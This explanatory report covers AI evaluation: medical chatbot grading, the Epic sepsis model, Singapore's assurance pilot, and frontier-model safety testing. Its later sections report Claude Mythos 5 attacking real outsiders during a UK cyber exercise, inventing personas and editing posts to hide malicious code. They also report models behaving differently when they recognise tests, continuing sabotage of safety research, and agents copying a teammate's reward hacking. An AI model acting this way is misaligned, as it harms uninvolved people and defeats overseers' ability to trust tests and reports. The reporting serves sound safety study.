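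The automatic graders may also be too lenient about missing information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the second half of users' last messages and checked whether models asked for the rest or answered anyway. The study compared four AI judges with a panel of two clinicians and the paper's author on 50 answers. The panel rejected 23 of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 16 of those 23, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 12 and Grok 4.3 passed 10. The sample is small and the author's vote counted, but all four judges made many more lenient errors than strict ones.

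### Advice that is safe for one person and dangerous for another

A reply that would be good for an average patient can harm someone with an unusual vulnerability. For example, advice to eat less and exercise more may suit a healthy adult who wants to lose weight but could be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of invented people with low, medium or high vulnerability, including details such as income, illnesses and family support. OpenAI's o3 then graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile of the person asking and once with one. For highly vulnerable people, the typical score fell from 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe")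 with it.

Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the person to the question. This raised the scores for highly vulnerable people to almost 4 but left a gap of about one point. It made little difference whether they chose the facts that professionals thought most relevant or those that users said they would mention, partly because the two lists were very similar.

The lower scores may be justified, but the size of the gap is doubtful because the grader was an AI model that nobody had checked against human experts. The grader was also told that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the ordinary scoring rules suggested, which could account for up to half of the two-point drop.

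Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scoring rules to real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated about one in five as high-risk. For 5,657 of the conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier chat. When that information was included, the judge reclassified about a quarter of the conversations it had rated low-risk as high-risk. Ratings changed most for conversations about fitness, which had seemed fairly safe without information about the users' illnesses.

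This is better evidence than invented profiles, although it measures an AI judge's opinion rather than harm to patients. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one, such as a missing referral to a doctor or unsafe advice about doses. Neither researcher checked for dangerous answers that the judge missed.

The share of high-risk conversations rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, while OpenAI's scores on HealthBench were improving. The rise may reflect longer conversations rather than worse advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation the score of its least safe reply, so longer conversations had more chances to fail. If each reply had a 5 per cent chance of being high-risk, 19 per cent of conversations with four replies would count as high-risk, and 34 per cent of those with eight. The results are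 still a reason for developers to check that better benchmark scores mean safer advice in use.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals faced the same problem before chatbots, with software that predicts which patients will become ill. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, sold hospitals a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

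Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63.

At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It still raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, so staff who investigated every alert would soon come to expect false alarms.

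The result also depended on timing. When the researchers included risk scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the model's performance rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figures. But by then doctors may already have suspected sepsis and ordered tests or antibiotics, and the model could use those orders in its predictions. A warning is much less useful if staff already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team included people who understood both medicine and statistics, and they needed both to see that the developer's figure did not show whether the model would alert staff to sepsis they had not noticed.

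### Repeated testing at each hospital

One outside test does not show that a model will work at another hospital, or at the same one a year later. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed *recurring local validation*. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test as its patients, equipment and procedures changed.

Local testing would have shown that the sepsis alerts in Michigan were poor before staff relied on them. It would also suit the note-taker, whose errors depend on local accents, rooms and types of consultation. But it is much harder for a small hospital. To estimate within five percentage points what share of sepsis cases a model catches, a hospital needs about 340 cases if the true share is one-third. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, that means about 5,000 admissions. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would need two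 and a half years, and the supplier might have replaced the model by then.

The hospital also needs someone to decide which patients really had sepsis and someone to analyse the results. Many hospitals skip this work. In a national survey covering 2023, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 65 per cent of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had checked it for bias. Better-funded hospitals were more likely to run these checks.

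Small hospitals could share the cost by pooling their records and employing one team to analyse them. Pooled results would be less informative about each hospital, so each would still need its own small test for common faults.

Regulators increasingly expect hospitals to do some of this evaluation. In England, one NHS standard requires manufacturers of health software to assess its clinical risks, and another requires organisations that deploy the software to make a separate assessment for their own setting. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI note-takers applies both standards. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 that recommends local testing and continued monitoring.

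General chatbots often escape the rules for medical devices. American law usually treats software that diagnoses patients as a medical device, but this depends largely on what the maker says the product is for, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Someone at home who asks it about a headache has no hospital to test it for them. Unless a regulator steps in, testing is left to the developer and any outside researchers who can recruit enough users.

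## Singapore's tests of AI applications

A hospital or bank may know its own work well but have no one who knows how to test AI. In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, to pair such organisations with outside testing firms. By May, the pilot had matched 17 organisations deploying AI with 16 testing firms.

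The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives the pilot's rules. Each application had to use a large language model, or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be in use or in preparation for use. The testing firms had to test the application itself, not only the underlying model, and a review of the deployer's paperwork did not count as a test. No organisation could test an application it had built or deployed. IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how participants chose which risks to test for and how they designed the tests, and did not ask to see the results.

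The 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking, health care and technology. Twelve were for staff and five for the public, and 12 of the 17 had a person in the workflow. The foundation counts 16 as live, although seven of those were trial versions or open only to selected users. Most summarised documents, looked up information or extracted data. Only three used a model to direct an agent, so the pilot is better evidence about office tools than about agents working on their own.

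### Colonoscopy summaries at a hospital

Changi General Hospital had built an application that summarizes eight facts from colonoscopy and tissue reports, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when to examine the patient again. The recommendation is supposed to follow an American guideline. The hospital hoped eventually to use the summaries without a person checking each one, so it needed an automatic test it could trust. It had been using a popular open-source score for summary quality. Such scores can give every statement equal weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps might still score well.

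SoftServe, a consulting company, replaced the single score with two checks, which it describes in the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). Hospital staff and clinicians recorded the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe then wrote ordinary programs to compare the application's facts with theirs, and turned the guideline into rules for checking the recommendation, so neither check needed an AI judge.

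The application sometimes made the right recommendation from wrong facts. Suppose that either five polyps or one large polyp calls for another examination in three years. If the application counts four polyps instead of five but detects the large one, it still recommends three years. Testing only the recommendation would miss the error, and the same miscount could lead to a wrong recommendation for a patient with five small polyps. SoftServe also found unusual cases that its own rules did not cover.

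The error rates are confidential. Even if a test on 100 reports found no errors, the true error rate could still be 3 per cent, and SoftServe thought measuring real-world accuracy would take about 1,000 reports. The company suggested showing the source sentence for each fact and sending doubtful summaries to a person. The published case study does not report whether the hospital did either.

### Emails to a bank's clients

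Standard Chartered was trying out a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, using their investment preferences and the bank's view of the markets. A relationship manager reviews each draft. The bank worried about false statements and about breaches of its own rules, such as a phrase that seems to promise a return.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC ran the tests. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), the bank supplied 20 invented client profiles, two drafts for each, and the instructions it had given the tool. The bank and PwC then made up more clients, including unusual ones. PwC turned the instructions into a checklist, and an AI judge checked which requirements each draft met. The judge also looked for statements that contradicted the client's data or had no basis in it. Human experts scored some of the drafts to check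 the judge's results.

This was a sensible way to test whether the tool did what the bank had asked. But the checklist came from the bank's own instructions, so the test would have missed any rule the bank had forgotten. The main tests also covered the bank's internal policy but not financial regulation. PwC and the bank, which wrote the case study together, call the findings valuable but do not disclose them or any changes to the tool.

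### A road safety chatbot

One of the few case studies to disclose a fault is about a chatbot on an insurer's public website. The chatbot gives driving advice from a document of about 200 pages. The testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers. It used AI models to write questions and sent the chatbot about 10,000 that the document covered, 100,000 on other driving topics and 50,000 adversarial ones. AI judges compared the answers with the source, and people checked the judges.

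The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports frequent "hallucinations" (statements with no basis in the evidence) and refusals to answer reasonable safety questions. Verify AI could not easily find the causes because it could not see which passages the chatbot had looked up. The case study gives no error rates and mentions no repair. Still, an outside tester found serious faults in a product that was already open to the public. Faults this common would probably have shown up in a few hundred questions, so the insurer could have found them much more cheaply.

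### Experts in the field and experts in testing

The pilot relied on two kinds of specialist, whose contributions are clearest in the test of a Malaysian customer service chatbot. Its maker, Fourtitude, feared that a model trained abroad would not recognise which remarks about race, religion or culture break Malaysian law or cause offence. The testing firm AIDX lacked this knowledge too, so Fourtitude wrote 68 questions on 34 sensitive topics. AIDX then reworked each question with ten methods of attack, such as trying to divert the chatbot from its task, which produced 680 more tests (the AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025)).

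AIDX also ran the same tests on the underlying model to see how much the application's safeguards helped. It reports that the safeguards made the chatbot safer, but the published chart uses disguised figures. Human experts reviewed only high-risk answers that had scored badly in the automatic test, so if the software had rated a local insult as harmless, nobody who knew Malaysia would have seen it.

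The two kinds of specialist worked together more closely at Changi Airport, where a chatbot answers travellers' questions. The testing firm Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic, using the airport's own information. Automatic judges checked the chatbot's answers for false statements, toxic language and needless refusals. Guardrails AI revised the judges three or four times until their decisions matched what the airport considered acceptable, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025). An airport executive says in Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) that the simulations revealed cases the airport had overlooked or tested too little. The comment is believable, although it comes from a customer and appears on the supplier's website.

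Experts in testing can still get statistics wrong. In a guest article in the pilot's main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. At that failure rate, 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. Testers would need about 92,000 to reach 99.99 per cent. A deployer who relied on the smaller figure would be far too confident in a test that found no failures.

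### What the participants found difficult

Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for offensive or dangerous content in public-facing applications. No public benchmark contains a particular bank's rules or hospital's reports. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or making suitable test data, and the hospital's old records needed new labels before SoftServe could use them.

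Deciding what to test was also hard. Published lists of AI risks are long, many of the tasks had never been automated before, and people disagree about what makes a good summary or email. Even standard measures can be ambiguous. One tester may call an answer "faithful" only if the source supports everything in it, while another may only require that the source not contradict it. If a medical summary mentions aspirin and the patient's file does not, the summary is faithful only under the second definition, and a doctor has to say which definition matters.

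The AI Verify Foundation concludes that experts in the field were essential at every stage: choosing risks and measures, labelling data, checking AI judges and interpreting results. It adds that organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time this work takes. AI judges saved some of that time. Human reviewers and AI judges were each used in 13 or 14 of the 17 tests.

Many pairs needed only 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases. The effort had little to do with the number of tests:

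| Application | Test inputs | Deployer's and tester's time |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy summaries | About 100 reports | About 30 hours in total |
| Bank emails | 20 client profiles and an unstated number of additions | About 100 hours and 520 hours |
| Airport chatbot, adversarial tests only | About 27,000 prompts | About 50 hours each, plus a week's work by the chatbot's developer |
| Road safety chatbot | About 160,000 questions | About 8 hours and 38 hours |

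Once Verify AI had its software running, asking another thousand questions cost very little. PwC needed people to turn the bank's idea of a good email into something a machine could check. A small organisation could probably afford the computing for such tests, which cost a few hundred dollars in the bank's project, but might struggle to pay for hundreds of hours of expert work.

Testers also had trouble deciding what result was good enough. AIDX tested a chatbot for Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, and scored its answers from 1 (fully compliant with a harmful request) to 5 (a safe refusal that redirects the user). In the AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025), AIDX warns that a score of 4.9 could hide critical risks. AIDX used about 500 benchmark questions. If 488 of 500 answers scored 5 and the other 12 scored 1, the simple average would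 be 4.9.

### The starter kit and the Sandbox

IMDA used the pilot to write voluntary guidelines and published version 1.0 in January 2026. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Deployers first choose which risks are relevant and what results they would accept. They then test the whole application and, if it does badly, its parts, such as the filter that screens users' messages. Finally, they decide whether the application has met their standard.

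The guidelines divide the work partly by type of risk. For undesirable content in a Western setting, IMDA recommends AILuminate, the general benchmark from MLCommons, and is developing others for Singapore and Southeast Asia. It recommends no public benchmark for bias or data leaks. What counts as a fair decision depends on the application's purpose, and what the application could leak depends on the data it can access.

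IMDA also rejects a single pass mark for all applications, since a diagnostic tool has to be more accurate than a customer service chatbot, so each organisation sets its own. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests two ways to do this. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however well the application does overall, and require it to be fixed and retested if even one occurs. For everything else, they can compare the application with its previous version, a similar product or people doing the same job. The first method would have dealt with the problem of the 4.9.

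The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025) reports that the sandbox added agents and data leaks to the pilot's scope. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026), a total that apparently includes the pilot's 17. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS returned for more tests, each with a different testing firm, presumably because they had found the first round useful.

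Even a specially designed test can leave out a lot, as one of the newer cases shows. JobStreet, a recruitment website, uses a language model to tell job seekers how well they fit a vacancy. To test it, AIDX invented about 5,000 profiles, in which otherwise identical candidates differed in race, gender, use of language, education or past employers, and checked whether the advice changed. It did not test for bias by age, marital status or disability, though Singapore's guidelines on fair employment cover all three. The work took AIDX 40 working days and JobStreet's parent company four (the AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*). AIDX says cost limited how many cases it could test.

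Deployers also need a way to tell good testing firms from bad ones. In May 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced that the foundation would accredit testing firms. The scheme was due to start by the third quarter of the year (EDB, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). A month earlier, Singapore had proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. Accreditation might catch mistakes like the one about 10,000 prompts, but it would certify testing firms, not the applications they test.

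### Whether anyone became safer

The pilot is good evidence that organisations can delegate testing this way. Seventeen organisations, including a hospital and an airport, let outsiders test their applications, and many of the tests took only a few weeks. The pilot provides almost no evidence on whether the applications did less harm afterwards.

All the deployers were volunteers, and a company that invites outside testers is probably more careful than one that does not. The pilot had no comparison group that went without outside testers or used only a general benchmark, so nobody can tell how much the testers added. The airport came closest to measuring an effect. One of its two testing firms planned a round of tests, a set of improvements and a second round of tests, but the case study does not give the results of either round. The pilot also did not follow the applications afterwards to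 count wrong follow-up dates or misled clients.

The participants also had reasons to present the work favourably. They supplied or helped to write the case studies, and testing firms hoped to find customers, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) advertises as a benefit of joining. Under the Sandbox's rules, results stay with the deployer and the tester unless either asks to share them. Regulators may observe, but a participant can exclude them. No application receives a certificate.

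This secrecy probably attracts deployers who would otherwise stay away. It also prevents other hospitals with similar applications from learning how often Changi's made mistakes, much as British banks in the 1980s and 1990s could not learn from one another's cash machine frauds. The foundation could ease the problem by publishing error rates before and after each repair without naming the deployer, and asking every participant a year later what had gone wrong in use.

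## Weapons knowledge, cyberattacks and misaligned behaviour in frontier models

The hospital and the bank in Singapore's pilot tested for harm to their own patients and clients. A hospital has good reason to check whether its software miscounts polyps, but much less reason to check whether the same model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and its staff would not know how. Someone who wanted such help would also look for the service with the weakest checks, so testing by every hospital in the country would do little good if one company skipped it.

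Developers call their most capable models *frontier models*. Developers and governments test these models for weapons knowledge, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and *misaligned* behaviour, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Some researchers doubt that testing the model helps much even with dangers like these. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. It might tell an employee that a project is due today and ask them to click on a link, and an honest email could use exactly the same words. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which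 the model has no access to, so developers could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in the places where attackers use its output. Defences against phishing, for example, include email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. Because any model can be misused, they want red teams to stop testing whether misuse is possible and instead give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They argue that outside groups should lead this work, because a developer is better off not knowing about a danger it cannot fix.

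They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Copying out memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They still think it reasonable for a model to refuse all nudes, because that inconveniences users much less than refusing all emails.

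Cullen O'Keefe replied that May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe accepts many of their points but objects to ruling out any one place for safety measures. Some measures make sense in the model and others in the application or the deployment context, and working out which requires care.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor never called work on models useless. Their correction about intimate images supports O'Keefe's side, because it shows that a model sometimes doesn't need to know the context, provided that refusing a whole category of requests does little harm. They also limited their argument mainly to misuse by people and said that it applied less strongly to accidents, so it has to be checked against each danger separately.

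### Specialists with secret knowledge

Private companies have difficulty testing AI models on nuclear weapons because their staff cannot recognise a dangerous answer unless they know which answers are correct. Governments keep much of that information secret and employ the specialists in the field.

In April 2024, the AI developer Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA red-teamed Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would share dangerous information. The work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Firstpost reported that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings, so outsiders could not judge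 how much the model knew.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could legally share outside classified settings. Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails.

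The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial ones. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company generated hundreds of test prompts from the NNSA's examples, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier.

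The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed dangerous prompts, which made up 3.8 per cent of the whole test and 5.2 per cent of the dangerous prompts. About 73 per cent of the test prompts were therefore dangerous (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In real use, by contrast, dangerous conversations are rare, even among those about nuclear matters.

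That makes the absence of false alarms less reassuring. If there were 500 prompts, about 135 were harmless. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms among 135 prompts is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 2.2 per cent. A million harmless conversations could then produce 22,000 false alarms. Some false alarms appeared when Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its real traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier worked well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them.

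The project gives some support to both sides of the 2024 argument. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that a model could reliably avoid helping bioterrorists only by refusing all bioengineering. The nuclear classifier did not have to flag all nuclear physics, since a whole conversation can contain signs that a single question lacks. But the classifier runs on Anthropic's computers and is not part of the model, so anyone who downloaded a model could run it without a classifier. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that whoever hosts a model should monitor it for misuse. In this project, specialists in government supply the knowledge and the developer builds and runs the check, while a deployer such as the hospital does not have to do anything.

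### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model may know a great deal about biology and still be of little help to someone with no laboratory experience. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about biological weapons, writing that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory and spreading the result.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The participants then attempted a core set of tasks, such as growing cells, in a real laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

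The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the practical work is hard for beginners, but it is weak evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would have missed a doubling of the success rate more than two-thirds of the time. When Hong and colleagues combined the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

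The trial also covered only novices. A trained biologist already has the practical skills, and may gain more from a model that fills a gap in knowledge. The trial used models from mid-2025, and those of December 2026 are far more capable. A trial like this takes months, so developers may release several new models before the results appear. It also needs a laboratory, and few deployers could run one.

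### What Claude Mythos 5 did in a British test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. The institute was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. As was common in such tests, it had given the agents access to the real internet, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

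UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had set up.

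In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. But it noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on someone being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

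Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. The test partly explains its behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went outside them. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

The worst outcome required open internet access and disabled filters, and an ordinary human reviewer stopped the attack. These facts could support the view that safety depends on the deployment context. The institute has since limited internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and added checks that each task is solvable. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves. But these precautions would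 not explain why the model attacked a stranger.

### Replaying the attack

During the exercise, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in a simulation, so it may have honestly believed they weren't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with invented responses from the internet, so that no real person was at risk.

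Agents on long tasks periodically replace their record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. From this edited summary, they let the model continue the task in some runs, and in others they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

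After about four such statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack or prepared to. With 16 statements in the summary, it did so in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25 runs, which is still a lot given that the prohibition was explicit.

Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they would say that attacking harmed real people. The result depends somewhat on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

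Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent, it treated the 2026 date as suspicious, although the year was 2026. All the bad arguments supported a conclusion that would let the model finish its task. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they did not have enough information about the training to check.

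The argument from phishing fits this case poorly. A model that writes a phishing email has no information about what is behind the link. Mythos 5 had the relevant context and could draw the right conclusion from it when asked. It failed in how it used the information, so a hospital or a software company cannot correct the failure by supplying more.

### The same temptation in a hundred scenarios

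To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated exercises in which a model that had run out of permitted options could attack an uninvolved outsider. They ran eight models through each exercise two to five times. The last column gives the main type of reason models gave for not attacking.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
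|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

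GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to carry out the attack, so it might well do worse where an attack is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because about three-quarters of its runs used up the available memory before the exercise was due to end.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

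GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty. In 89 per cent of its runs, it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt, so its 32 per cent may overestimate how often it would attack on the real internet. Still, the exercise had not given it permission to attack outsiders, real or simulated.

Researchers cannot ignore bad behaviour whenever a model's output describes its surroundings as fake, since such statements are sometimes wrong. OpenAI found them in 0.76 per cent of its own staff's real work with one model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which people had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations'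 systems. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it the next month in a batch the search had left out.

### Why good conduct may not carry over

Developers train a model on a limited set of situations and reward the behaviour they want, but many different tendencies can earn the same rewards. One model might avoid harming strangers, while another does so only until a difficult task gives it a reason to think the strangers are not real. The two will behave identically in almost every ordinary conversation and differ only in situations like the British exercise, which may be missing from both the training and the tests.

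A developer could respond by testing more situations, and for ordinary errors that works. An AI note-taker that mishears doses will mishear them in a test as well, provided that the recordings are realistic. Behaviour that depends on whether a test is going on is different, because every test has that feature in common. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, then

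rate seen in tests = (1 − r) × m

A model that misbehaves once in 100 tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, will appear to misbehave once in 1,000. If it recognises every test, it will get a perfect score however many contexts the testers try.

Even a simple program can evolve to behave differently under test. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria with simple self-copying programs that evolved inside a computer. To prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while, then began to climb again. The test inputs were always the same, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they met those inputs. Faster mutants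 that kept copying during the test were deleted, so the test had selected for programs that could recognise it.

Replaying real conversations makes it harder for models to recognise tests, but the method is more difficult to use with agents. In separate tests, UK AISI examined whether models would continue an act of sabotage against safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. The institute advised caution even about the good results, because models were getting better at recognising tests and the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

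### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Nearly all these tests examine one agent at a time, while companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) studied what happens when one member of a team cheats by getting credit for a task without properly doing it. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents.

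Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, which suggests that seeing the method mattered more than seeing it rewarded. The agents later cheated on new tasks too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

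The network figures alone do not establish copying, since neighbours may cheat because they face the same temptation. The 94 per cent figure is stronger evidence of copying because it concerns agents that had seldom cheated on their own. But it comes from experimental tasks in which cheating was possible and visible, so a software company cannot use it to predict how many of its own agents will cheat.

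A developer that tested each of these agents alone would have judged most of them honest. The company that deploys the team is better placed to test it as a group, because it decides how many agents there are, what they can see of one another's work and who checks the result. That part of misalignment testing can reasonably be left to the deployer. But when agents from different companies meet on a public website, much as the British institute's agents came across one another's messages on a software-sharing site, no single deployer is in charge of the group.

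### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, has tried to judge misalignment from inside the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a trial assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. In October 2026, METR published a review of the part on misalignment in high-stakes settings from a risk report that Anthropic had released in August. In that part, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. The report also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

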